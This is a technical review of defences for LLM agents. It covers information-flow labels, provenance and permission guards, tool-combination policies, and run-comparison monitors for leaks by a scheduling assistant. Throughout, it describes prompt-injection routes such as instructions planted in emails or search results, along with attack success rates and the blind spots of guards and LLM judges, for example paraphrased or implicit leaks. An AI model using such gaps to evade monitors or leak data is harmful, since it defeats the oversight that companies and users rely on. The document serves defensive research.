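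FORGE's event graph also lets a policy require that something happened earlier. Under one policy, a coding agent may publish its code only if a passing security scan depends on every recent edit, so a scan made before the last edit doesn't count. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, Palumbo and colleagues turned an airline's written rules into Datalog. Three recent models completed 81.5% of the airline tasks with the guard and 74.7% without it, because the guard's refusals gave the agents a chance to correct their mistakes.

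Costa and colleagues measured how much hiding data helps. The table shows the share of clean AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label rules, one label for the context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Label rules with Fides | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Fides recovered much of the lost utility except on travel tasks, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completed 68% of the travel tasks with Fides. The researchers counted no successful attacks when they enforced the rules. When they hid data without enforcing the rules, 21 attacks succeeded, because the model could open an infected variable and continue.

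Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of Fides's developers, argue that such comparisons exaggerate how much label rules hinder agents. The unguarded agent works with nobody checking its calls, whereas many real products ask a person to approve each call with serious consequences. They therefore counted approvals in runs without attacks. With GPT-5, an agent that needed approval for every consequential call completed 35.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, while Fides, which asks only when a call breaks a rule, completed 57.1%.

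Their own agent, Prudentia, extends Fides with a planning model that is given the labels and rules, and it completed 72.7% of tasks without approval. With unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 80.0% and Fides 78.9%, but Prudentia needed an average of 7.3 approvals across all its completed tasks, compared with 41.3 for Fides. Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because the user can approve data instead of calls. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. This assumes that she reads the email carefully, since any hidden instruction in it becomes trusted too.

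In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL and Fides with newer models. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed between 35% and 60% of clean tasks, depending on the model. The most effective type of attack succeeded in 0.32% of cases with Qwen-3.8-27B but in 36.09% with GPT-5.6 Luna. CaMeL completed at most 3.75% of tasks on AgentDyn, where agents often have to follow instructions they find along the way. This makes sense because CaMeL fixes its plan before reading anything.

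The results for Fides conflict. Li and colleagues report that up to 40.48% of attacks in WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, succeeded against Fides, a higher rate than with no defence. Kolluri and colleagues report that Prudentia stopped every attack on WASP and that Fides performed similarly. In Kolluri and colleagues' setup, the agent can't click or type after opening text written by other users, so a 40% success rate suggests that Li and colleagues connected or labelled the web pages differently. Each team was also comparing Fides with its own system.

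### Provenance without permission

PACE combines two checks. Its provenance check looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to a harmful effect and proposes to cut it, usually by blocking the call. Its permission check compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorizes. Li and colleagues credit a third component, boundary adaptation, with reducing needless refusals. They turned the three components on and off in every combination and ran each version on the same 1,167 cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. These are some of the results:

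| Components in use | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Provenance | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Permission | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Provenance and permission | 0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| All three | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The provenance check alone was secure on these benchmarks mainly because it blocked so much. On AgentDyn, it proposed a cut for 88% of the calls the guard examined. When both checks run and the permission check approves a call, PACE can let it proceed even if the provenance check would have blocked it. That recovers much of the lost utility, but PACE can no longer guarantee that it has cut every path it found.

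Li and colleagues conclude that the permission check provided most of the security. Their results fit the AgentDojo comparison by Palumbo and colleagues, in which agents completed far more tasks under the policy that also took the user's request into account. Agents constantly have to act on data from outsiders, so a guard that checks only where the data came from will block a lot of legitimate work.

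### Harmless data with a secret label

The email about Friday contains nothing secret, but it inherits a secret label if the model has opened the salary file. One remedy is to label smaller pieces of data. Fides can treat an email's sender as trusted and its body as untrusted, so the model can still use the sender's address after Fides hides the body. Hiding the data entirely works better, but only if the model can choose its next step without reading it. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as requiring the agent to act on what it finds.

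Costa and colleagues regard many of the resulting failures as correct. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what a rule against acting on untrusted text is supposed to prevent. The employee who wanted her bill paid may disagree, so a practical system must let her make an exception.

Prudentia lets the user mark untrusted data as trusted, but it deliberately has no equivalent for secret data. Kolluri and colleagues reason that whether a secret may be revealed depends on the situation, so the user should approve each message separately. If the assistant had opened both files, the employee would have to approve even the email about Friday.

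PACE compares the arguments of a call with values it has already seen. This produces fewer false alarms than assuming that everything in the context influenced the call. PACE recognizes a protected value in certain encodings, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces. For example, it could catch "62,000" in an email but miss "a little over sixty thousand".

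### Information carried by the choice of action

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to invite the partner to a meeting only if the department's salaries total less than 2 million. The invitation doesn't mention salaries, and its text comes entirely from the employee. But if the partner knows about the condition, he can tell whether the total is below 2 million by whether he receives an invitation.

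Fides does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove that its label tracking can enforce a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which means that if the agent takes the same steps in the same order, changing the secret data does not change what an outsider can read in the results. The property does not cover what an outsider learns from the agent's choice of steps or their timing.

They reply that full protection would make agents nearly useless, because it would forbid almost any call with a publicly visible effect once the agent had used secret data. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, accept the same compromise. The compromise is reasonable when the main danger is an injected order to copy out a file. It offers little protection in the case Pandey and colleagues describe, where a scheduling assistant's choice of free slot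 reveals why someone is busy.

Yes-or-no answers create a similar leak. Each one reveals at most one bit, but 17 of them can identify any whole number below 131,072, which includes most salaries. Fides's labels limit the size of each answer but do not count how many the model has received. A company could add a running total like the one Pandey and colleagues used for calendar disclosures.

### Memory that outlasts a task

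Labels also have to persist after a task ends. If the assistant copies a salary into its notes on Monday and reads them on Thursday, the guard must still treat the figure as secret. In Costa and colleagues' model, a tool that writes to storage passes the label on to whatever it writes, so only Purchasing could read the notes. This works if every tool that can store data does the same.

Ji and colleagues describe two problems that can arise when an agent's context persists between requests. If the provenance graph persists too, an old web search appears to influence every later call, and the guard blocks harmless calls. If the guard clears the graph, an attacker can use a search result to plant an instruction telling the model to grant access to the user's location at the next request. The instruction stays in the model's context, but the guard no longer has a record of where it came from.

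SEAgent therefore clears both after each request and stores past requests and tool results in a separate log, with their origins. When a new request arrives, a language model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent returns them to the context and restores their connections in the graph. Ji and colleagues argue that this adds no new way to attack the agent, because the selecting model can't alter the entries and each one comes back with its original label.

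The selecting model can still leave out something the agent needs. In a test with this memory turned on, 50.0% of SEAgent's calls were correct on tasks with two tools, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary agent that kept its whole history. SEAgent did slightly better than the ordinary agent on tasks with one tool and clearly better on tasks with three or more (77.8% against 66.7%).

Palumbo and colleagues examined a harder case with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that talks to several people and keeps one memory for all of them. When the user's manager asks about a meeting, the assistant can reveal something the user said in private about his health. The researchers divided the assistant into four agents with separate memories and had FORGE check every message between them.

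In their example, the manager's agent asks when Alex is free. A second agent, which has access to Alex's private conversations, replies that he has doctor's appointments on Tuesday and Wednesday and has been stressed about a client. A rule that uses a language model to check for personal reasons rejects this answer. The second agent then rewrites it without access to the original conversations and gives only the times when Alex is available.

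A strict secrecy label would have blocked the second answer too, because those times also come from private data. The language model's judgment makes a useful answer possible, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a cleverly worded disclosure. They use a stricter rule for the results of an unreleased product, which FORGE delivers to a client only if the event graph contains a vice president's approval, however the agent words its answer.

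## Checking combinations of tools before a session starts

With label tracking, the assistant can open the salary file, and the guard then has to check every later email. A company could instead decide before the session starts to give the assistant a tool that reads salaries or one that emails outsiders, but not both. If no combination of the permitted calls can do harm, their order doesn't matter and the guard needs no record of the run.

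Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple version for developers. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. The finance assistant has all three, because it reads outsiders' invoices, opens the salary file, and sends emails and payments. The rule addresses only prompt injection, so an agent that reads only trusted files complies with it but can still email a salary to the wrong person by mistake.

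Noyan proposes withdrawing a permission instead of refusing the session. Under the sample company policy, an agent that would have both `database_read` and permission to send external email or web requests loses the outgoing permission. Noyan concedes that this would disrupt ordinary work that involves sending database results to another internal system by web request, and has not yet tested this part of the design.

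### Why the whole set matters

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states the idea mathematically. Suppose capabilities u₁ and u₂ together make a forbidden capability f possible, but neither does so alone. Then {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe but {u₁, u₂} is not, so approving tools one at a time can't guarantee that the set is safe.

Removing a capability never makes a safe set unsafe. Every unsafe set therefore contains at least one minimal unsafe set, one that becomes safe if any member is removed. A company could list the minimal unsafe sets once and check whether each session's tools include any of them. AgentCap's analyzer classifies pairs of capabilities, which would be enough if every minimal unsafe set had two members, but a minimal unsafe set can have three or more.

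### Merging the policies of several tools

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft described in July 2026, checks the whole set. When a session starts, it either merges the policies of all the requested tools into one or refuses the set. Each tool's policy has six parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Controls | Security requirements from a NIST catalogue, each set to Allow, Restrict or Deny |
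| Sensitivity | The highest level of data the tool handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted |
| Transmission ban | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation |
| Direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it, does both or works only internally |
| Zones | The parts of the network where the tool may run |
| Lifetime | The longest session the tool allows |

The merger has four steps, and DSCC can refuse the set at any of them:

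1. It looks for plain contradictions, such as one tool that bans external transmission and another whose policy permits it to operate on the public internet.
2. For each control, it takes the strictest setting that any of the tools has.
3. It combines the rules on data. The session gets the highest sensitivity of any tool, a transmission ban if any tool has one, and only the zones that all the tools share. DSCC refuses the set if no zone remains. It also refuses an outbound tool if the session has a ban or handles data that is Confidential or above.
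4. It compares the controls with the combined data flow. If the set includes an outbound tool and data above Public, a Deny on information flow or on the network boundary leads to refusal.

A session that passes gets the shortest lifetime of any of its tools. In clearance mode, the default, the third step also requires every tool to have the session's highest sensitivity level. The looser taint mode drops this requirement, but a lower-level tool's output keeps the higher label.

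Schneider and colleagues' catalogue has policies for a file reader, a database tool and an email tool. The table applies them to three of the finance assistant's tools, with the database policy for `list_transactions`:

| Part | `read_file` | `list_transactions` | These two together | `send_email` | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls at Deny | Information flow | None | Information flow | Network boundary | Information flow, network boundary |
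| Controls at Restrict | Access | Access, least privilege | Access, least privilege | Secure transmission | Access, least privilege, secure transmission |
| Sensitivity | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Internal | Confidential |
| Transmission ban | No | No | No | No | No |
| Direction | Internal | Internal | Internal | Outbound | Includes outbound |
| Zones | Any | Any | Any | Any | Any |
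| Lifetime | 48 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | None, since DSCC refuses the set |

The assistant may read files and list transactions in one session, but DSCC refuses to add `send_email` in either mode. In clearance mode, the email tool's level is too low for Confidential data. In taint mode, the session would combine an outbound tool with Confidential data. Relabelling both reading tools as Internal would not help, because the Deny on the network boundary would still stop the set at the fourth step.

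The email policy is incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue. The fourth step, read literally, would refuse the email tool even by itself, because the tool is outbound, handles Internal data and has a Deny on the network boundary. These policies prevent the salary leak, but they also prevent any email based on a file.

The catalogue has no payment tool. If the company gave `send_money` an outbound policy like the email tool's, the assistant could not read an invoice and pay it in the same session. If the company classed payments as internal and Confidential, DSCC would allow both tools in one session, but it would not prevent six payments of 500, because they all use the same tool.

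### Adding a tool can only tighten the result

Each part of the merged policy is a maximum, a minimum or an intersection, so adding a tool can never relax it. A new tool can raise the sensitivity or shrink the list of zones, but it cannot make a set acceptable once DSCC has refused it. Schneider and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has approved a set can therefore concentrate on what a new tool adds.

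The reviewer has to compare the new tool with the merged policy, however, and not just with each existing tool. Suppose three tools may run in these zones:

Z₁ = {A, B}, Z₂ = {B, C}, Z₃ = {A, C}

The first two tools can both run in zone B, the last two in zone C, and the first and last in zone A. Every pair is compatible, but no zone permits all three tools, so DSCC refuses the triple. A guard that checked only pairs would accept it.

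Schneider and colleagues' fourth step can also produce such cases in taint mode, although they identify zones as the only source. Suppose one tool is outbound, another handles Internal data, and a third has a Deny on the network boundary, with no other restrictions. The fourth step refuses a set only if all three features are present, so it refuses the three tools together but not any pair of them.

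### What the refusal rates measure

Schneider and colleagues ran every pair and triple from a catalogue of 32 tools and 16 policies through DSCC. Several tools can share a policy, and the main results count combinations of different policies:

| Combinations | Total | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
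| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These figures count refused combinations, but nobody checked how many of those could do harm or how many a real task would need, and the test included no attacks. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 refused pairs failed only because the two policies had different sensitivity levels. A company that gave most of its tools the same level would get a much lower refusal rate from the same algorithm.

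Triples are refused at a higher rate than pairs because each triple contains three pairs and so has more chances to include a refused one. Every refused triple contains a refused pair, and none of the 16 policies restricts zones, so the higher rate is not evidence of dangers that only triples create.

The catalogue also includes the usual tools of a coding agent, with the shell labelled Restricted, file reading and editing Confidential, and web search Public. With these labels, clearance mode would prevent an agent from both editing a program and running it from the shell. Taint mode permits that combination but still bars web search from the session, so the agent could not look up an error message.

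Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often a similar check raises a false alarm. They collected 1,520 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, from the public registry ClawHub. Software assigned each skill up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and compared those capabilities with ten forbidden combinations. 651 skills passed on their own, but the check flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills.

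They then sampled 200 matches between a flagged pair and a forbidden combination. Two language models labelled each match, and a person who could see their labels made the final decision. After weighting by how common each combination was, they estimated that only 18.2% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. For the most common combination, reading files and sending data out, the reviewer confirmed two of 20 matches.

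Many false alarms came from the software that assigned the capabilities, which could react to a phrase such as "no API keys needed" in a skill's description. The 18.2% figure can't be applied to DSCC, because people write its labels by hand, but it does show how far the number of flagged combinations can be from the number of dangerous ones. The check took less than a millisecond for each newly installed skill, so false alarms are a much bigger problem than computing time.

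### Revoking a session that has already started

A tool's policy describes the data the tool is supposed to handle, but the agent may open something more sensitive. In its second phase, DSCC therefore looks up a label for each file or record the agent opens. The session takes on the highest sensitivity level opened so far, and a transmission ban on any item applies until the session ends. If the agent then tries to use an outbound tool, DSCC revokes the session and permits no further calls.

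The three runtime checks that Schneider and colleagues list all depend on the transmission ban, not the sensitivity level. If someone labelled the salary file Confidential but forgot to add the ban, these checks would not stop an upload.

They demonstrate the second phase with three scenarios. In one, an agent queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and DSCC revokes the session. But the first phase would have refused that session in either mode, because the session combines a Confidential tool with an outbound one. The second phase would be more useful when a tool labelled Public opens a confidential document stored in the wrong place.

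### Vetting tools singly and checking their order

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) vets each tool alone before admitting it, and checks combinations only when the agent makes the calls. Because a malicious tool can have an honest-looking description, the system also records the tool's system calls, runs it in a mock environment and analyses its source code. It then applies rules written in Answer Set Programming, a logic language, to admit, restrict or reject the tool.

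The researchers tested 16 tools, half of which were malicious versions of real ones with their descriptions unchanged. They added one kind of evidence at a time:

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Benign tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 | 5 |
| Also system calls | 5 | 0 |
| Also mock runs | 6 | 0 |
| Also source code | 7 | 2 |

Source code revealed one more malicious tool, but also powerful functions in benign ones, such as a terminal controller that can run programs and capture the screen. The rules admitted no benign tool without restrictions, whatever the evidence. With only 16 tools, one different decision would noticeably change these results.

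The main example of a bad combination involves two benign tools, one that queries a database and one that updates projects on GitHub. Vetting admits both, because neither can both read sensitive records and send data out. The user's task permits each call too. At runtime, a rule like this one blocks the workflow:

```
block(Workflow) :-
    earlier(Workflow, Call1, Call2),
    reads_sensitive(Call1),
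    updates_external(Call2),
    not transfer_allowed(Workflow).
```

The agent could still update GitHub first and query the database afterwards. DSCC would not allow a Confidential database tool and an outbound GitHub tool in the same session, whatever the order of the calls. ToolGuardian's rule is still coarse, because it doesn't check whether the update contains anything from the database. An update that marks a task as finished would also fail if it came after the query, unless the company made an exception for that workflow.

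Ravindran and Deochake tested the runtime checks on 12 scenarios with a single call and eight with several. The logic rules, an ordinary Python version of them, and a language model with detailed instructions each decided all 20 correctly. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show mainly that the code matches the intended policy. In a more informative test, they removed the rules on combinations from the Python version, which still decided every single-call scenario correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight with several calls.

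### Refusing in advance or tracking the run

An advance check doesn't need a record of what the agent has read, so it still works if restoring a checkpoint erases that record. The employee also learns about a refusal before any work starts, whereas a runtime guard might let the assistant pay a supplier and then block the email that confirms the payment.

Schneider and colleagues argue for strict policies because a company can correct a policy that blocks legitimate work, but it can't recall data that has left its systems. This argument assumes that users won't turn the policy off. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, object that a fixed policy can prevent harmful combinations only with blanket restrictions, which users are "sure to disable quickly". In their example, which they observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku, an agent copies a configuration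 file that contains a secret key into a new project and later publishes the project on GitHub. A rule against editing files and publishing in the same session would prevent the leak, but developers need to do both all the time.

The objection seems to rule out clearance mode as the only guard for an office assistant. Refusing a combination of tools in advance works when no job requires it, such as a tool for unreleased financial results together with one that posts to social media. When a job requires both tools, the guard's decision has to depend on what the agent has already done.

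Meta suggests a compromise that needs very little memory. An agent may start with access to the internet but not to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The finance assistant could exchange emails with a supplier, then lose its email tool for the rest of the session once it opened the salary file. The guard would also have to disable payments at that point, because any instruction hidden in the supplier's emails would still be in the model's context.

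## Violations visible only when two runs are compared

To arrange a meeting, a scheduling assistant must both read a private calendar and write to outsiders, which is a risky combination. In the example from Pandey and colleagues, the assistant is allowed to share when an employee is free but not why she is busy. Suppose slot 9 is taken, and slots 10 and 11 are free. The assistant offers slot 10 if the appointment in slot 9 is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview.

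An outsider who knew the pattern could infer from an offer of slot 11 that she has an interview. To find the fault, a guard would need to compare this offer with the one the assistant would have made if the appointment had been different.

### Policies about sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of policy. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. Access control is a trace property because it requires each operation to match the requester's rights. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, with each system represented by all the traces it can produce. One example is a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's runs. A single slow run doesn't break this policy, since enough fast runs can bring the average down.

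The best-known hyperproperty in security is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs do not affect what people without clearance can observe. In the form relevant here, a violation is a pair of runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs.

Clarkson and Schneider call a policy k-safety if any violation can be proved with at most k finite traces. Suppose a system splits a secret into five shares and must never reveal all five across its runs. If each run reveals one share, proving a violation takes five runs. The safety properties that a guard can enforce by watching a single run are 1-safety, and the scheduling policy is 2-safety.

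### Purpose as a formula

Pandey and colleagues describe a run t with three functions. The declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs are low(t), the sensitive information the agent may read is hi(t), and what it discloses is obs(t). The policy's author supplies two more functions. D picks out the part of the sensitive information that the purpose authorizes the agent to use, and α picks out the features of a disclosure that matter to the policy. A set of runs satisfies the purpose policy if, for every pair t and t′ in the set,

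low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In words, two runs that agree on everything the purpose authorizes must disclose the same thing. The scheduling assistant breaks this rule:

| | Run a | Run b |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, low | Schedule a team meeting | Schedule a team meeting |
| Sensitive information, hi | Slot 9 is an ordinary meeting | Slot 9 is a confidential interview |
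| Authorized part, D(hi) | 9 busy, 10 and 11 free | 9 busy, 10 and 11 free |
| Relevant disclosure, α(obs) | Slot 10 | Slot 11 |

The first three rows satisfy the condition on the left of the arrow, but the disclosures differ. The function α should ignore harmless changes in the greeting but keep the offered slots, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing D and α for a real workflow can take a lot of human judgment.

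### Why one run is not enough

Their main theorem is about guards that examine one run at a time. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any run t and consider the set that contains only t.
2. The formula then compares t only with itself. Since α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t)), the set satisfies the policy.
3. A guard raises a false alarm if it flags a run that complies by itself. By the second step, every run does.
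4. A guard that never raises a false alarm therefore never flags any run.
5. Such a guard detects no violations of the purpose policy.

A second assistant shows why this difficulty is real. It always offers slot 11 when slots 10 and 11 are both free, so its offer reveals nothing about the appointment in slot 9. On the day of the interview, the two assistants produce identical runs, and the guard must either block both, including the one that leaks nothing, or allow both and miss the leak. Pandey and colleagues use a similar pair of agents to extend the result to models that choose partly at random.

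The proof makes no assumption about how the guard reaches its decision. A more intelligent judge doesn't help, and neither does a more detailed record of the same run.

### What the theorem leaves open

A guard can still stop these leaks if it also blocks some harmless messages. For example, it could refuse every message to an outsider once the assistant has read the reasons for the employee's appointments, but this would also prevent most of the scheduling.

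The theorem also matters only if the assistant can choose what to disclose. If the company requires it to offer the earliest free slot in a standard message, the authorized information determines the whole message, and a guard can check each offer against the calendar. Pandey and colleagues prove that the overall policy becomes an ordinary single-run policy when the other rules leave no such choice. A company could impose such rules deliberately, but an assistant that always offers the earliest slot can't consider which times the employee prefers.

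Nor does the theorem imply that a guard with one run can do no better than guess. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit that depends on how different clean and leaking runs look:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of a guard's accuracy on clean runs and its accuracy on leaking runs. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of run is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if no run could be of both kinds. Suppose an assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of clean runs and 70% of leaking runs. If the offer is the only clue, TV is 0.2 and no guard can exceed 60% balanced accuracy.

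Language models can fall far short of this limit. Xu asked nine models whether a reply to one customer contained another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Telling seven of them to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. When clean and leaking replies had identical distributions, the same instruction made no difference, as the formula requires.

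### How much existing guards observe

The comparison of guards by Pandey and colleagues has nine levels, each with more information than the one below. The table shows how many of their eight classes of violation a guard at each level could cover:

| Level | Information added | Classes covered | Systems placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | The current action | 0 | Human approval of each tool call |
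| P1 | An estimate of the user's intent | 1 | Task Shield |
| P2 | Labels for data and purpose | 2 | |
| P3 | A provenance graph | 3 | RTBAS |
| P4 | Consent for each action | 4 | |
| P5 | Delegated authority and whether it is still valid | 5 | CaMeL |
| P5+ | A cumulative record of intent and consent | 6 | |
| P6 | Transfers between separate domains of data | 7 | Fides, SafeFlow |
| P7 | Other runs with the same purpose | 8 | None of the six |

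Task Shield compares each action with the user's task, while RTBAS and SafeFlow track labelled data. The guard that kept a running total of calendar disclosures is at level P5+. At P6, a guard can cover one of the seven classes, explicit flows of labelled data, only with some false alarms.

Pandey and colleagues assigned each system the highest level its published design could plausibly support, without running it. A real implementation might therefore cover fewer classes because of a bug. An implementation could cover the last class only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms. The number and order of the middle levels depend on how the researchers divided the violations into classes, but the gap at the top does not.

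The researchers also built a program called AL-Synth that searches for violations in a simplified model of an agent. For the scheduling policy, it runs two copies of the model side by side and looks for two permitted runs that agree on the authorized information but differ in what they disclose. Clarkson and Schneider had proved that any k-safety policy on one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property on k copies of it, so this approach works generally, and a guard with both runs can use an ordinary check.

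AL-Synth's shortest scheduling violation takes three calls in each run: one collects the calendar, one works out the free slots and one sends the offer. Pandey and colleagues reproduced it in LangGraph with a guard that checked tool permissions, purpose labels, provenance and consent. The guard allowed all three calls in both runs.

### What the judges and a real agent did

In the study of nine language-model judges, the researchers wrote ten versions of the scheduling scenario and ran each three times. When the judges saw one call at a time, only Kimi-K2.6 ever blocked the violation, in three of 30 trials. It also blocked a call in one of 30 harmless control trials, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in two. Kimi-K2.6's three blocks therefore more likely reflect general caution than detection of the leak.

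When the same models received both runs together, eight of them identified the violation in all 30 trials. Llama-4-Maverick identified it in only 17, so detection depends on the model even when it can compare both runs. Every pair tested involved a violation, so the results don't show how often the models would wrongly flag two compliant runs.

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether a real agent would leak in this way. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through 80 scheduling episodes in which the free and busy slots stayed the same and only the hidden reason varied. They required it to share slots in a high proportion of episodes, since an agent that refused to share anything would also appear safe. They found no leaks, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on the leak rate per episode.

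The researchers' first analysis found a difference between the two conditions that remained stable across repeated tests. When they read the messages, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that occurred more often in one condition because of its phrasing. The software had used the wrong α in the formula, and a live guard with the same mistake would have raised false alarms about a compliant agent.

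### Running the agent a second time

A live guard can't rely on waiting for a suitable second run, because a run with the same calendar except for a different appointment in slot 9 may never occur. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, propose that the monitor construct the missing trace with a function called a generator. They prove under what conditions constructed traces can safely replace observed ones. For example, if the monitor raises an alarm because no matching run exists, its generator must cover every run the system could produce.

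For the scheduling assistant, the guard could copy the calendar, change the interview to an ordinary meeting in the copy, and run the agent on both versions. It would have to simulate tools with outside effects during the second run, or the assistant would send two invitations. If the offers differed, the guard would hold the message back.

It is tempting to save the cost by asking a language model to imagine the second run. Xu tested this on the version of the customer-data task where a single reply gives no clue. The table shows the average balanced accuracy:

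| Information given to the judge | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's correct data | 68.2% | 100% |

The imagined result matched the real one 1.2% of the time. When it didn't match, the model had usually repeated the value it had already seen. The judges needed both a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing it with the first. The figures for the customer's correct data cover six models, all of which scored 100% with the rule.

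Randomness makes the comparison harder because an agent that runs twice on the same calendar may word its message differently or even offer a different slot. In Xu's tests, comparing only the requested piece of data across replays was 88.4% accurate with two replays and 99.3% accurate with four. But when leaks could also appear elsewhere in the reply, this method caught only 1.4% of those outside the requested field. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of them but wrongly flagged 75.7% of clean replies. A guard that compares only the offered slots would similarly miss a hint in the rest of the message.

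Some guards against prompt injection already run the agent a second time. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the user's request with a neutral one and treats a call as suspicious if the agent still proposes something similar. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request but weakens any instructions in the text that tools have returned, and allows a call only if the agent still proposes it. In tests, AttriGuard stopped every standard attack, but it reduced utility by about 3% and used twice as many tokens. Attacks optimized against it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

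The overhead of a second run is therefore acceptable for at least some agents. But neither system would detect the scheduling leak, because neither changes the reason for the appointment while keeping the free slots the same.

Comparing runs also shows only what influenced a call, not whether the user authorized that influence. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the agent looks up Alice's account number, the result has to influence the payment. The paper tests 24 pairs of cases in which the authorized action is identical and only the source of one required value changes. It uses a score that measures how much outside text influenced the call. In every pair, the score made the action look more like an attack when the value came from a legitimate tool result than when it came from the request.

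Ahad and colleagues then tested AttriGuard on matched actions. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases isolate one difficulty, so these rates do not predict how AttriGuard would perform on everyday tasks. The purpose formula partly avoids the problem because D specifies which information may influence a disclosure, but someone still has to define D correctly.

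### Auditing agents offline

An auditor can make the same comparisons before a company deploys an agent, using invented calendars and simulated tools, so the employee doesn't have to wait for a second run. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves that noninterference is equivalent to the absence of a causal effect. An auditor can therefore run a controlled experiment, changing the secret and testing statistically whether the disclosures change.

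The test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an audit of this kind, and its eighty episodes could easily miss a slight bias. Xu shows that detecting a difference of size ε in the agent's behaviour takes on the order of 1/ε² runs in each condition. Detecting a shift from 50% to 51% in how often the agent offers slot 11 therefore takes about 25 times as many runs as detecting a shift from 50% to 55%. However, an outsider could learn little about any one appointment from a slight bias.

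No finite number of runs can rule out a leak in an agent that behaves randomly. Li and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic form of noninterference as a standard for judging PACE, their provenance and permission guard, but do not claim that PACE achieves it. An audit applies only to the model and situations it covered, so a company would have to repeat it after changing models. Even a thorough audit cannot stop a leak during a live session.

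The other detection option is to use a single-run guard, tolerate its false alarms, and send doubtful cases to a person. But a person who sees only the offer of slot 11 lacks the same information as the guard, so human review helps only if the reviewer can find out what the assistant would have offered had the appointment been different.

### Writing the message without the secret

Preventing these violations removes the need to detect them. If the assistant uses only the authorized information when it writes to outsiders, its messages can't depend on anything else. Pandey and colleagues compare this with secure multi-execution, which *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) introduced for ordinary programs.

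Their method runs a program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, public and secret, it works like this:

1. The public run receives default values in place of secret inputs. Only this run can produce public output.
2. The secret run receives all the inputs, but it can produce only secret output.

For the scheduling assistant, the public run would receive a calendar in which every appointment is marked only "busy", and it would write to outsiders. The secret run would receive the full calendar and report to the employee. Whether an appointment is an interview could not influence the offer, because the public run makes the offer without that information.

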